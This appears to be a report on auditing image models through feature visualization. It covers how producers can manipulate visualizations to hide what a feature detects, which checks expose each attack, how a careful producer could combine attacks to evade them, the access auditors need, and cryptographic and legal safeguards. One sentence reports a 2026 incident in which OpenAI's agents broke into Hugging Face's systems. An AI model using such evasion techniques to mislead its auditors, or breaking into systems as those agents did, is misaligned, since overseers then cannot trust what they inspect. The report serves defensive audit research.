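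A later layer might even recover the concept perfectly. Imagine two units, each either on or off, where an image shows a rifle exactly when one is on and the other is off. If all four combinations are equally common, each unit is on for half of the rifle images and half of the others. LEACE would remove nothing, and any weighted sum of the two units would have an AUROC of 0.5. But the next layer could detect rifles without error by computing the absolute difference between the units, which takes two ReLU operations.

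*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes two other erasure methods with different goals. RLACE optimizes an edit against a linear predictor trained to recover the concept. SPLINCE erases a concept while preserving the activations' relation to the label the model is supposed to predict. This could help an auditor erase "uniform" from a rifle detector without making it worse at detecting rifles.

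If the model's answers change after erasure, the auditor can't be sure that the model used the concept itself. Removing the direction for rifles, for example, may also remove information about uniforms or dark metal. If the answers stay the same, the auditor has good evidence that later layers didn't need what was erased, but only for the images and outputs tested.

### Does the model represent the concept, or use it?

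A model *represents* a concept if the concept can be recovered from its activations. It *uses* the concept if changing only that concept in an image affects the model's output. Probes test whether a model represents a concept, while behavioural tests and the effects of erasure are evidence about whether the model uses it.

A model can represent a concept without using it. For example, CLIP's representations contain information about the pattern on a bird's belly, but that information wouldn't help a weapon detector built on CLIP. Similarly, the networks trained without backpacks never output "backpack", but Denain and Steinhardt suggest that removing a class has little effect on what a network learns, because classes share most of their features. A probe might well detect backpacks in such a network, although nobody has tested this.

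It is hard to imagine a model whose output depends on a concept it lacks entirely, because some information about the concept must reach the output. But a person may not recognise that information as the concept. For example, a model might treat photographs of rifles differently because it responds to long, dark, narrow shapes. None of its feature visualizations would show a rifle, and an auditor could truthfully report that no single unit was specific to rifles, even though the model's behaviour depended on them.

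Whether an auditor needs to know if a model uses a concept or only if it represents one depends on what the producer claims. If the claim is that a hiring model ignores gender, the auditor should measure whether gender affects the model's decisions, since fairwashing can make the top images look balanced while the bias remains. If the claim is that a general-purpose image encoder can't help anyone identify weapons, evidence about its current outputs is not enough. Even if the encoder only represents the concept, a customer with access to its representations could train a linear probe on a few labelled photographs and build a system that uses the concept.

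## How can an auditor detect a manipulated visualization?

An auditor can detect most of the published manipulations by comparing a feature's synthetic picture with the photographs that activate it most. This check exposes Gradient Slingshots, but ProxPulse defeats it by changing both kinds of image. Other checks can catch ProxPulse, but researchers have tested few against a producer who prepares for them.

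### Comparing the picture with real photographs

Gradient Slingshots trains a network to keep its activations on real images close to their original values. Bareeva and colleagues therefore expected the real images that most strongly activate a manipulated feature to still show what it detects. If those images show rifles while the synthetic image shows a penguin, the auditor has a reason to investigate.

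To test this, they ranked a large set of test images by activation, before and after the manipulation. They then compared the two top-100 lists, A and B, using the *Jaccard coefficient*,

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is the number of images on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common. Two lists of 100 that share 50 images have a coefficient of 50/150, or 0.33, so the coefficient is lower than the share of images that stayed.

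| Feature | False picture | Jaccard coefficient | Images that stayed in the top 100 | Images of the false concept in the new top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault rifle (CLIP ViT-L/14) | Gentoo penguin | 0.84 | about 91 | none |
| Wolf spider (ResNet-50) | Dalmatian | 0.56 | about 72 | one, in first place |

The overlap for the wolf spider may be lower partly because ImageNet's validation set has only 50 photographs of wolf spiders, so at least half of the unit's top 100 images must show something else. Those images can change without affecting how well the unit detects spiders.

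The Dalmatian in first place is more worrying because an auditor who looked only at the most activating photograph would have seen a match with the false picture. The top nine photographs as a group still matched the original concept for both features.

Bareeva and colleagues also show the nine most activating images from their other experiments. They found that the attack can substantially change which images rank highest, but that looking at more of the highly activating images "often recovers the original concept". They give no overlap scores for these cases, and "often" suggests that this check may sometimes fail. For an important feature, an auditor should therefore look at perhaps a hundred photographs instead of the customary nine.

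### What the auditor can see without the original model

An auditor who has only the manipulated model can't calculate the Jaccard coefficient, because it requires the original model's ranking. The figures show that the photographs remain informative after the attack, but Bareeva and colleagues did not measure how well an auditor would notice that a picture and a set of photographs don't match.

The picture and the photographs can also disagree in a network that no one has manipulated, for example when a unit responds to several unrelated things. Suppose a model has 1,000 features, the producer has manipulated one, and the picture and photographs seem to disagree for 5% of the others. The auditor would have about 50 false alarms and one real case to investigate.

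The auditor can investigate each case without guessing what the producer is hiding. If the picture shows a penguin, the auditor can collect photographs of penguins and measure how strongly they activate the feature. In the manipulated weapon detector, the feature's AUROC for gentoo penguins was only 0.62, and none of the 40 gentoo photographs in the test set reached the top 100. A real penguin detector would have ranked most of them near the top. The auditor can reject the label "penguin" before learning that the feature detects rifles. If an unmanipulated feature fails the same test, its label is also wrong.

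Bareeva and colleagues note that their method relies on labelled test data and may work less well on images unlike those the model was trained on, where top natural images are a less reliable guide. The choice of images matters in their example, since they added 40 rifle photographs to the ImageNet validation set. With no rifles in the collection, an auditor could still notice that the top images contained no penguins, but might not find out what the feature detects.

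### When both kinds of image are false

The comparison also detects push-up and push-down, which replace the top natural images but hardly affect the synthetic picture. Fooling circuits and silent units should produce a mismatch too, because they leave a unit's response to photographs almost unchanged.

ProxPulse is the exception, because it can make both synthetic and natural images support the same false label. Geirhos and colleagues also warn that adding natural images may not make synthetic ones reliable.

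But ProxPulse also left nearly identical synthetic pictures across a layer. Nanfack and colleagues measured the average CLIP similarity between the pictures of different channels:

| Attack and layer | Average similarity between pictures |
|---|---|
| Push-down, AlexNet conv5 | 0.872 |
| ProxPulse, AlexNet conv5 | 0.983 |
| Push-down, AlexNet conv4 | 0.870 |
| ProxPulse, AlexNet conv4 | 0.988 |
| ProxPulse, early layer of ResNet-50 | 0.975 |

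The push-down values should be close to those of an ordinary network, since push-down barely changes synthetic pictures. An auditor can calculate this score without the original model and look for layers where it is unusually high. An auditor could also use it to detect the 512 nearly identical pictures that Geirhos and colleagues made with silent units, but not Gradient Slingshots, which changes one feature's picture and leaves its neighbours' pictures almost unchanged.

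### Removing parts of the network

Inspecting the architecture can reveal the extra components that fooling circuits and silent units add. If the producer offers an explanation for a suspicious component, the auditor can test the explanation by disabling the component and generating the visualization again.

For silent units, the formulas of Geirhos and colleagues imply that deleting the added part should leave accuracy unchanged and bring back the original picture, because the unit's original computation is still in the network and the added part outputs zero for photographs. In a fooling circuit, the auditor can fix the classifier's output at 1, the value it gives for photographs. The circuit then passes on the original unit's response to every image, so the search should produce the original unit's picture.

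Pruning does something similar, but the auditor doesn't need to know which part is suspicious. When Nanfack and colleagues kept only the 30% of the network that mattered most to a conv5 channel, ProxPulse's false picture disappeared and the original returned. For a conv4 channel, they pruned the network to three levels, and the false pattern faded as they removed more.

These are two examples from AlexNet, and a network pruned that heavily may no longer reproduce the unit's response well. The recovered picture gives the auditor something to test with photographs, but it isn't a reliable label by itself.

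Pruning should also work against silent units. The added component outputs a constant zero for photographs, so its weights get the lowest possible score and pruning removes them first. The effect on Gradient Slingshots is harder to predict, because that method changes weights the network also uses for photographs. Bareeva and colleagues did not test pruning.

### Repeating the search with other settings

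Rerunning the search from new random noise doesn't help detect Gradient Slingshots. Across 100 runs for the manipulated wolf spider unit, CLIP similarity to the Dalmatian photograph had a standard deviation of only 0.02. Agreement between repeated runs is therefore no evidence that a visualization hasn't been manipulated.

It is unclear how far from the usual noise an auditor would have to start to escape the manipulation. In the ResNet-50 experiment, the starting noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 in each of the roughly 150,000 numbers that describe an image. A typical starting point was therefore about 4 units from the average, but the paper gives the slingshot zone a radius of only 0.01. If both figures use the same measure of distance, the attack worked far outside the zone it was designed for, and an auditor who started from slightly different noise would not escape it.

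Larger steps are not a reliable defence either. The proof for Gradient Slingshots requires a step size below 1/γ, which was 0.005 for ResNet-50. The search used 0.01 and still ended at the false picture, although it also used Adam and capped the length of the gradient, neither of which the proof covers.

Switching to MACO also failed to remove the false picture in the one network where Bareeva and colleagues tried it, and the silent-unit attack still worked when the search began from a photograph. Bareeva and colleagues don't report starting the search from a photograph, or using pixel coordinates on a network manipulated for Fourier coordinates. A search that stays close to natural images, such as one using an image generator, might do better against all of these attacks, because they all rely on the search moving away from such images.

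### Comparing activation sizes and processing paths

The large activation gap that silent units exploit doesn't prove manipulation, because honest visualizations usually have one too.

An unusually small gap might be more informative, because Gradient Slingshots can work with a low peak. For the two transformers, Bareeva and colleagues set the peak's intended height to 1.0. If some photographs activate a feature well above the height of its false peak, they will activate it more than the synthetic picture does. An auditor could easily check for this reversal, but Bareeva and colleagues don't report the activations needed to tell whether it occurred, and a producer could choose a higher peak.

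The layer-by-layer comparison by Geirhos and colleagues is less useful for detecting manipulation, because even unmanipulated visualizations of Inception-V1 score low through most of the network.

### Comparing with an earlier version

An auditor who has a version of the model from before the manipulation can compare its pictures with the current ones, as the researchers did. For Gradient Slingshots, the wolf spider unit's picture would stand out, because the other units' pictures mostly stayed the same.

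The auditor has to allow for changes caused by ordinary training. In conv5 of AlexNet, retraining without an attack changed the ranking of photographs far less than push-down did. But two versions of a model separated by months of honest development could differ much more, so the auditor would need to know what kind of training was done in between.

### Measuring the suspected concept

The most direct check is to measure the feature's AUROC for the suspected concept. Gradient Slingshots barely changes this score, so an auditor who tested the supposed penguin feature on rifles would have found that it detects them.

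This check can also catch ProxPulse. Bareeva and colleagues applied ProxPulse to the wolf spider unit of ResNet-50 with two settings. Accuracy fell from 76.13% to 69.03% with one and 58.51% with the other, but the unit's AUROC for wolf spiders stayed at 1.00 with both. The result might differ in hidden layers, where ProxPulse can change a unit's responses much more.

Top natural images can suggest which concepts to test, which is another reason to look beyond the first nine.

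### Which checks reveal which manipulations?

In the table, "yes" means that the check would give an auditor reason to be suspicious. "Tested" means that an experiment made the relevant comparison, even if it was not designed to test a defence. "Inferred" means that the answer follows from how the manipulation works.

| Check | Fooling circuit | Silent units | Gradient Slingshots | Push-up and push-down | ProxPulse |
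|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare synthetic picture with top natural images | Yes, inferred | Yes, inferred | Yes, tested | Yes, tested | No, tested |
| Inspect the architecture | Yes, inferred | Yes, inferred | No, inferred | No, inferred | No, inferred |
| Change the search settings | No, tested for some settings | No, tested for some settings | No, tested for some settings | No, inferred | Unknown |
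| Look for repeated images across a layer | No, inferred | Yes, tested | No, tested | Push-up yes, tested; push-down unknown | Yes, tested |
| Prune and visualize again | Unknown | Yes, inferred | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, tested on two channels |
| Compare activation sizes or processing paths | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Compare with an earlier, unmanipulated version | Yes, tested | Yes, tested | Yes, tested | Yes, tested | Yes, tested |
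| Measure the suspected concept on photographs | Yes, inferred | Yes, inferred | Yes, tested | Unknown | Yes, tested on one unit |

The table describes the attacks as their designers built them. Several of the "yes" entries depend on choices that a producer could easily change. For example, looking for repeated images works against silent units only because Geirhos and colleagues gave every unit in the layer nearly the same picture.

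### What if the producer expects the check?

A producer who knows how the auditor will look for manipulation can prepare for it. The producer can retrain the weights to get past an architecture inspection, and can choose a different picture for each feature so that none repeat. If the producer expects a comparison with an earlier version, they can manipulate the model before saving the first version they hand over.

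Of these checks, comparing synthetic images with photographs has come closest to being tested against a producer who prepared for it. Nanfack and colleagues designed ProxPulse to change both kinds of image, and it succeeded. But they did not try to evade the other checks, and a manipulated layer would look strange to anyone who viewed several of its channels together.

A more careful producer might combine Gradient Slingshots with push-up. Suppose the auditor has 50,000 photographs without rifles, including 100 of penguins, and the feature originally ranks every rifle photograph above all of them. The producer retrains the feature to rank the 100 penguin photographs above the rifles. Both the synthetic picture and the top 100 photographs now show penguins, and penguin photographs activate the feature strongly. But its AUROC for rifles has fallen only from 1.00 to 0.998, because the rifles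 still outrank 49,900 of the 50,000 other photographs.

Neither Bareeva and colleagues nor Nanfack and colleagues tried this combination, and it might reduce accuracy or affect other features. But by this arithmetic, the producer would have to change very little of a feature's behaviour. Nanfack and colleagues observed in their work on push-up and push-down that taking a maximum discards important information about what a unit does. The top 100 of 50,000 photographs provide only slightly more information than the maximum.

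An auditor could counter the combined attack by removing every photograph that matches the picture's label and ranking the rest again. With the penguin photographs removed, the rifle photographs would rank highest. This would also help with unmanipulated features that respond to several things, since it would reveal the weaker responses.

Pruning has been tested against only part of an attack designed to defeat it. CircuitBreaker changes the scores that decide which weights pruning keeps, so a producer can interfere with the method. But Nanfack and colleagues used it to preserve the inspected unit's original picture. They did not combine altered scores with a false picture, which a producer would need to do for the false picture to survive pruning. They leave defences against their attacks to future work.

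Auditors can make a manipulation harder to prepare by deciding the details of their checks after the producer has delivered the model. For example, an auditor could choose the starting images, the amount of pruning and the collection of photographs at random. The producer would then need a manipulation that works across a range of possible searches and image sets, but none of these experiments measures how much accuracy the model would lose as a result.

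The producer has the fewest ways to evade detection when the auditor measures the feature's response to a named concept, such as rifles, on newly collected photographs. To pass, the producer would have to stop the feature from responding to rifles in photographs the producer has never seen. That would change the feature itself, and the model would need to detect rifles another way, perhaps through many weak features that only a linear probe would reveal.

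## What access does an auditor need?

An auditor needs to read a feature's activations to measure how it responds to new photographs. Making synthetic visualizations also requires gradients, which few producers give to outsiders. But even complete access to the weights doesn't make a visualization trustworthy if the producer chose those weights. The producer should therefore have to finalize the model before learning how the auditor will test it and on which images.

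### From supplied pictures to full weights

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. With *black-box* access, the auditor can send inputs to the model and see its outputs. *Grey-box* access adds some internal information, such as activations. *White-box* access covers everything inside the model, including weights and gradients, and lets the auditor train it further. *Outside-the-box* access covers information about how the producer built and tested the model, such as training data, code and internal test results.

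A producer might offer less than any of these and hand over only a set of feature visualizations. These would be very weak evidence, because the producer could mislead an auditor without manipulating the model. They could make many pictures of each feature and submit the most harmless-looking ones, or submit pictures of a different model.

Black-box access lets the auditor test the model's behaviour, which would be enough to catch the weapon detector that ignores assault rifles. It doesn't reveal the model's hidden features. If the producer also provides activations, the auditor can find a feature's top natural images, measure its AUROC for a named concept and train linear probes.

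Synthetic visualizations normally need gradients because images contain so many numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. Each step of the search requires an estimate of how a small change to each number would affect the feature. A program with access to the weights can calculate all these gradients in a single backward pass through the network. An auditor who could only read activations would have to change one number at a time, which would take about 150,000 queries per step, or 385 million for the 2,560 steps that Olah and colleagues used. The auditor could reduce this number by, for example, estimating the gradient from random changes or searching the much shorter code of an image generator. But the estimates are less exact, and a generator may add its own details to the picture.

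The weights don't have to leave the producer's servers for an auditor to run visualization or pruning. Casper and colleagues describe *de facto white-box* access, in which an interface runs whatever analysis the auditor requests but doesn't let the auditor copy the weights. Such an interface is hard to make both flexible and secure, because some harmless-looking results, such as the product of a weight and the activation it multiplies, could let someone reconstruct the weights.

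The auditor also has to trust that the interface returns genuine results. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated a developer who sometimes answers a query with the model's response to a different input. They trained 1,500 small classifiers, then trained detectors to tell genuine responses from substituted ones. Detectors given only the classifiers' predictions did no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.50 regardless of the number of queries. Averaged over all the amounts of data and computing power tested, the raw score behind each prediction added 0.08 to the AUROC, the last hidden layer 0.06, the first hidden layer 0.05, and the middle layer almost nothing. Even with every layer, the average AUROC was only about 0.69.

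These classifiers took five numbers as input, so the figures are weak evidence about large vision models. The simulated developer also returned real activations, but for the wrong input. Goyal and colleagues expect faking many layers consistently to be harder than changing an output, but they didn't test this.

An auditor who has the weights can run the model on their own computer, so they don't need to trust an interface. They can also inspect the architecture for added components, disable suspicious parts and use any visualization method.

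Training data can reveal some problems more directly than any feature visualization. An auditor who looked through the weapon detector's training labels could find the mislabelled rifles without examining any features. The auditor would need some assurance that the producer had trained the model on this dataset, since a dishonest producer could supply a corrected copy.

Casper and colleagues also recommend giving auditors the old and new versions of the weights when a producer claims to have fixed a flaw. Having both versions would help auditors detect manipulated visualizations, and training records could show what happened between the two.

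### Why the weights are not enough

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests alone can't support a rigorous audit. A model has too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter and tend to miss rare failures such as backdoors. Gradients make the search for failures much more efficient. Casper and colleagues also argue that examining a model's internals can provide evidence that it lacks a capability, whereas a finite number of queries, without further assumptions, can only show that a failure exists.

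Their example is a language model that might adapt its answers to a user's political views. If a classifier can't predict from the model's internal representations whether the user is conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence against this behaviour than a set of unbiased answers. The argument is persuasive for linear probes, which the auditor trains and tests on their own data. It is much weaker for feature visualizations, because the producer can influence what they show.

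Full access lets an auditor see exactly what the model computes, but not what a feature visualization means. When the manipulated weapon detector produces a picture of a penguin, the weights and gradients are genuine and the search has worked correctly, but the auditor would be wrong to infer that the feature detects penguins in photographs. Casper and colleagues say that white-box access is necessary but not sufficient for a rigorous audit. They also warn that producers can exploit black-box explanation methods to hide harmful decisions, and Gradient Slingshots extends this warning to a white-box method.

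Another experiment by Goyal and colleagues suggests that a classifier trained to recognize manipulated models could fail on new attacks, even if the auditor has full access. They trained detectors to recognize language models' lies from internal activations. With full access, the detectors had an average AUROC of 0.99 on the type of lie they had been trained on but only 0.67 on other types. For some types, more access made the results worse.

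*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, because it provides concrete evidence about the system, works for every kind of model and carries less risk than deeper access. It also claims that black-box results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. That claim is too strong if the producer can recognize the auditor's queries or answer them with another model.

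For some claims, deeper access adds little. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers and estimated how much each one's average predictions differed between two groups. Access to hidden layers reduced the estimation error by 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor's own model was reasonably large. The small gain from hidden layers makes sense, because the difference between groups depends only on the classifier's outputs.

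### Which claim needs which access?

The table gives the least access that could support each claim, assuming that the producer's interface returns genuine results.

| Claim | Minimum access | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a rifle doesn't change the model's answers in images like those tested | Queries with the auditor's own photographs | Rifles may matter in other contexts |
| The model's average predictions are the same for two groups | Queries with images labelled by group | The model may treat other groups differently |
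| This feature detects rifles | The feature's activations on the auditor's photographs | The model may not use the feature |
| A linear probe can't detect rifles in this layer | All of the layer's activations on labelled photographs | The layer may encode rifles in a more complicated way |
| The standard search returns this picture | Gradients | The picture may misrepresent how the feature responds to photographs |
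| The producer added no components to fool the search | Architecture and weights | The producer may have retrained the existing weights |
| The picture is the same as in an earlier version | Gradients for both versions | The earlier version may be manipulated too |
| The training data labelled rifles correctly | Training images and labels | The producer may have trained the model on other data |
| The deployed model is the audited one | Proof that its answers come from the audited weights | The audit may have missed something |
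| Nothing in the model detects rifles | No level of access is enough on its own | A combination of units that nobody tested may detect them |

Only two of these claims require at least gradient access, and both are about the visualization itself. To check claims about what a feature detects or how the model behaves, the auditor needs photographs more than gradients.

### Fixing the model before choosing the tests

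The auditor should choose the details of the audit only after the producer has delivered the final model. For synthetic visualizations, these details should include the search method and the type of starting image, since starting from a new sample of the usual noise doesn't expose Gradient Slingshots.

An auditor who is free to choose the method can also more easily try many settings and report only the pictures that support a particular conclusion. A public source of random numbers would protect both sides. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) uses timestamped public random bits to set the order in which a model sees its training examples. An auditor could use bits published after the model's delivery to select the audit settings, so that neither side could choose them in advance.

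There are no agreed rules for this part of an audit. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) says that research on the inner workings of neural networks has no standardized system for checking its experiments. It suggests some basic rules in the meantime, including: testing a method on random or full samples, reporting negative cases, and running the method on networks with random weights to make sure the apparent findings disappear. For feature visualization, this would mean showing the pictures for every feature in a random sample, and checking that a network with shuffled weights doesn't produce equally convincing pictures.

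### Images the producer has not seen

The auditor's photographs also have to be new to the producer, who could otherwise tailor the model to them. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes models that passed an accuracy audit with over 99% on the audit data but scored below 30% on fresh data from the same source.

Their main example is an insurer that wants to deny claims but must pass an accuracy test. The insurer knows the test cases in advance and puts them in its training data with the correct answers. For each case, it adds near-copies in which one attribute, such as the size of the claim, is slightly higher or lower, and labels them all "deny". With 1,000 test cases and 20 attributes, this makes 40,000 near-copies. A decision tree trained on this data answers every test case correctly and denies almost everything else.

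The training procedure itself is normal, so checking that the insurer followed it wouldn't reveal the problem. Common statistical comparisons of the training and audit data wouldn't reveal it either, because the insurer can add more copies of the audit data until the two look alike. In some experiments, the attack worked even when the attacker had seen only a small part of the audit data.

Luck and colleagues attacked models' outputs rather than hidden features, but a producer who had the auditor's photographs of rifles could try something similar and train a rifle detector not to activate on exactly those photographs. The statistical guarantee by Yan and colleagues wouldn't help, because it assumes that the images are a random sample and that nobody has adapted the feature to them.

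An auditor who sends photographs through the producer's interface reveals them to the producer. Luck and colleagues conclude that reusing a test set is unlikely to be secure once the model's owner has learned much of it. The auditor would need new photographs for the next version of the model, or a way to run the test where the producer can't see the images.

### Is the audited model the one in use?

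After the audit, the producer could deploy a different model, but a *cryptographic commitment* makes this detectable. The producer puts the weights and a random number through a mathematical function that produces a short code, then publishes the code. Nobody can work out the weights from the code, and the producer can't find other weights that match it. An auditor who has the weights and the random number can recalculate the code and confirm that it belongs to the model they examined.

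A customer who uses the deployed model doesn't have its weights, so the producer needs another way to show that the answers come from the committed model. It can use a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. With each answer, the producer would send a proof that the committed weights, applied to the customer's input, produce that answer.

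The same technique lets an auditor test a model without seeing its weights. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues developed a protocol for this called ZKAudit. The producer publishes commitments to the training examples, trains the model and proves that each training step was correct, then publishes a commitment to the finished weights. An auditor can then send a program to run on the data and weights, and the producer returns the result with a proof that the program was run correctly.

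The method worked for small image classifiers. On three datasets of skin diseases, flowers and cars, the number format that the proofs require lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points. Proving one training step on a single image took 47.5 to 328.3 seconds, depending on numerical precision, while checking the proof took about a hundredth of a second. An audit for copyrighted images in the flower dataset cost $108.

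In principle, the auditor's program could be a feature visualization. If each step of the search took as long to prove as a training step, proving a single picture made in 2,560 steps would take between 34 hours and 10 days. The proof would show only that the search had run correctly on the committed weights, so it would still be valid if the manipulated weapon detector produced the picture of the penguin.

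A proof of training might offer more protection. Gradient Slingshots requires a special training objective, so a producer who had to prove they had used only the ordinary objective couldn't apply the method in its published form. ZKAudit also reveals the model's architecture. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues consider this a limitation, but it would help an auditor look for fooling circuits and silent units.

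But the protocol allows training to start from a public model, which someone may already have manipulated. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues also acknowledge that it doesn't protect against manipulated training data. The attacks on synthetic visualizations described so far change the architecture or the training objective, and it is unclear whether a producer could get the same effect just by choosing the training data.

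Luck and colleagues found that six of nine published schemes for cryptographic certification were at least partly vulnerable to forged training data. The cryptography worked as intended, but it certified only how the model behaved on a particular dataset. Their remedy is to keep the test data independent of both the model and its training data by having the producer commit to the model before the auditor draws the test data.

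Zero-knowledge proofs still require too much computation to be practical for language models with tens of billions of parameters, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). However, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes newer methods that combine proofs over many training steps more efficiently.

A less computationally demanding option is a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a computer that hides data and programs from the machine's operator. It can also confirm to outsiders which model and test it ran. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* describes safety tests run in such an environment. An auditor could presumably run a full visualization search there without seeing the weights or revealing the test photographs, but would have to trust the hardware. *Show Me You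 Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits in which the parties want to rely on cryptography alone, and trusted hardware where they are willing to rely on it.

### Security, trade secrets and cost

Producers have legitimate reasons to limit access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that even output probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture. Auditors who work for several companies might pass on technical knowledge without meaning to, and a malicious auditor could misuse a version of the model without its usual safeguards. Supervising an audit also takes staff time. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues add that the two sides may not find a qualified auditor whom both trust.

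Casper and colleagues think producers can reduce the risk of leaks to about the level they already accept from their own employees. Besides restricted interfaces, they suggest that auditors work at the producer's offices, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities, and sign confidentiality agreements like those used in financial auditing. They also worry that weak audits can do harm by giving the public unjustified confidence in a system. This concern applies particularly to feature visualization, since a set of harmless pictures could look like thorough evidence to someone who doesn't know that a producer can change them.

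So far, outsiders have received little access to the most advanced models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that access to model internals is still highly limited, and that developers decide whether to grant any access at all. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators often get access for days rather than weeks. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation of the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The three researchers were limited to six days and seven agreed questions, and they couldn't query the main model involved.

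These examples mostly concern language models. A small image classifier is easier to hand over and takes fewer resources to examine, but its producer may be just as protective of it.

### What the law grants

The European Union's AI Act gives some auditors a legal right of access. An independent organization called a *notified body* must assess whether certain high-risk systems meet the Act's requirements. Other high-risk systems need only an internal check by their producer.

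Under the European Commission's *Annex VII* text, a notified body examines the technical documentation and, where relevant and necessary, has full access to the training, validation and testing data. It can demand further tests from the provider and must carry out its own if the provider's tests are unsatisfactory. It gets access to the trained model and its parameters only if this is necessary, all other reasonable means have proved insufficient, and it makes a reasoned request. Even then, laws protecting trade secrets and intellectual property apply.

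A notified body would therefore usually have to try other methods before it could make its own synthetic visualizations. This order is sensible for most claims in the table above, since tests with photographs are more informative than synthetic visualizations. But the main reason to use feature visualization is to discover concepts that nobody had thought to test for, and this order could prevent the body from doing so. The right to the provider's test data doesn't give the body images that the provider hasn't seen, so it would need to bring its own photographs when it carries out its own tests.

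The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, amended the AI Act and postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. The European Commission had previously said these would start on 2 August 2026 or 2 August 2027, depending on the provision. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Under the amended Act, notified bodies' rights to access data and models also apply to high-risk AI covered by certain EU product laws.

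General-purpose models come under separate rules. Article 92 of the AI Act allows the Commission to evaluate such a model to judge compliance when the provider's information isn't enough, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can request access to the model through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code.

A code of practice for general-purpose models also calls for companies to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it doesn't define "appropriate". They propose three levels, roughly corresponding to black-box, grey-box and white-box access, each with more information about the model than the last. The middle level includes activations, and the highest adds gradients. An evaluator at the middle level could therefore find the natural images that activate a feature most, but would normally need the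 highest level to make a synthetic visualization.

Neither Annex VII nor Article 92 mentions feature visualization or any other interpretability method. They grant access to data, models and code, and leave the choice of method to whoever carries out the assessment.
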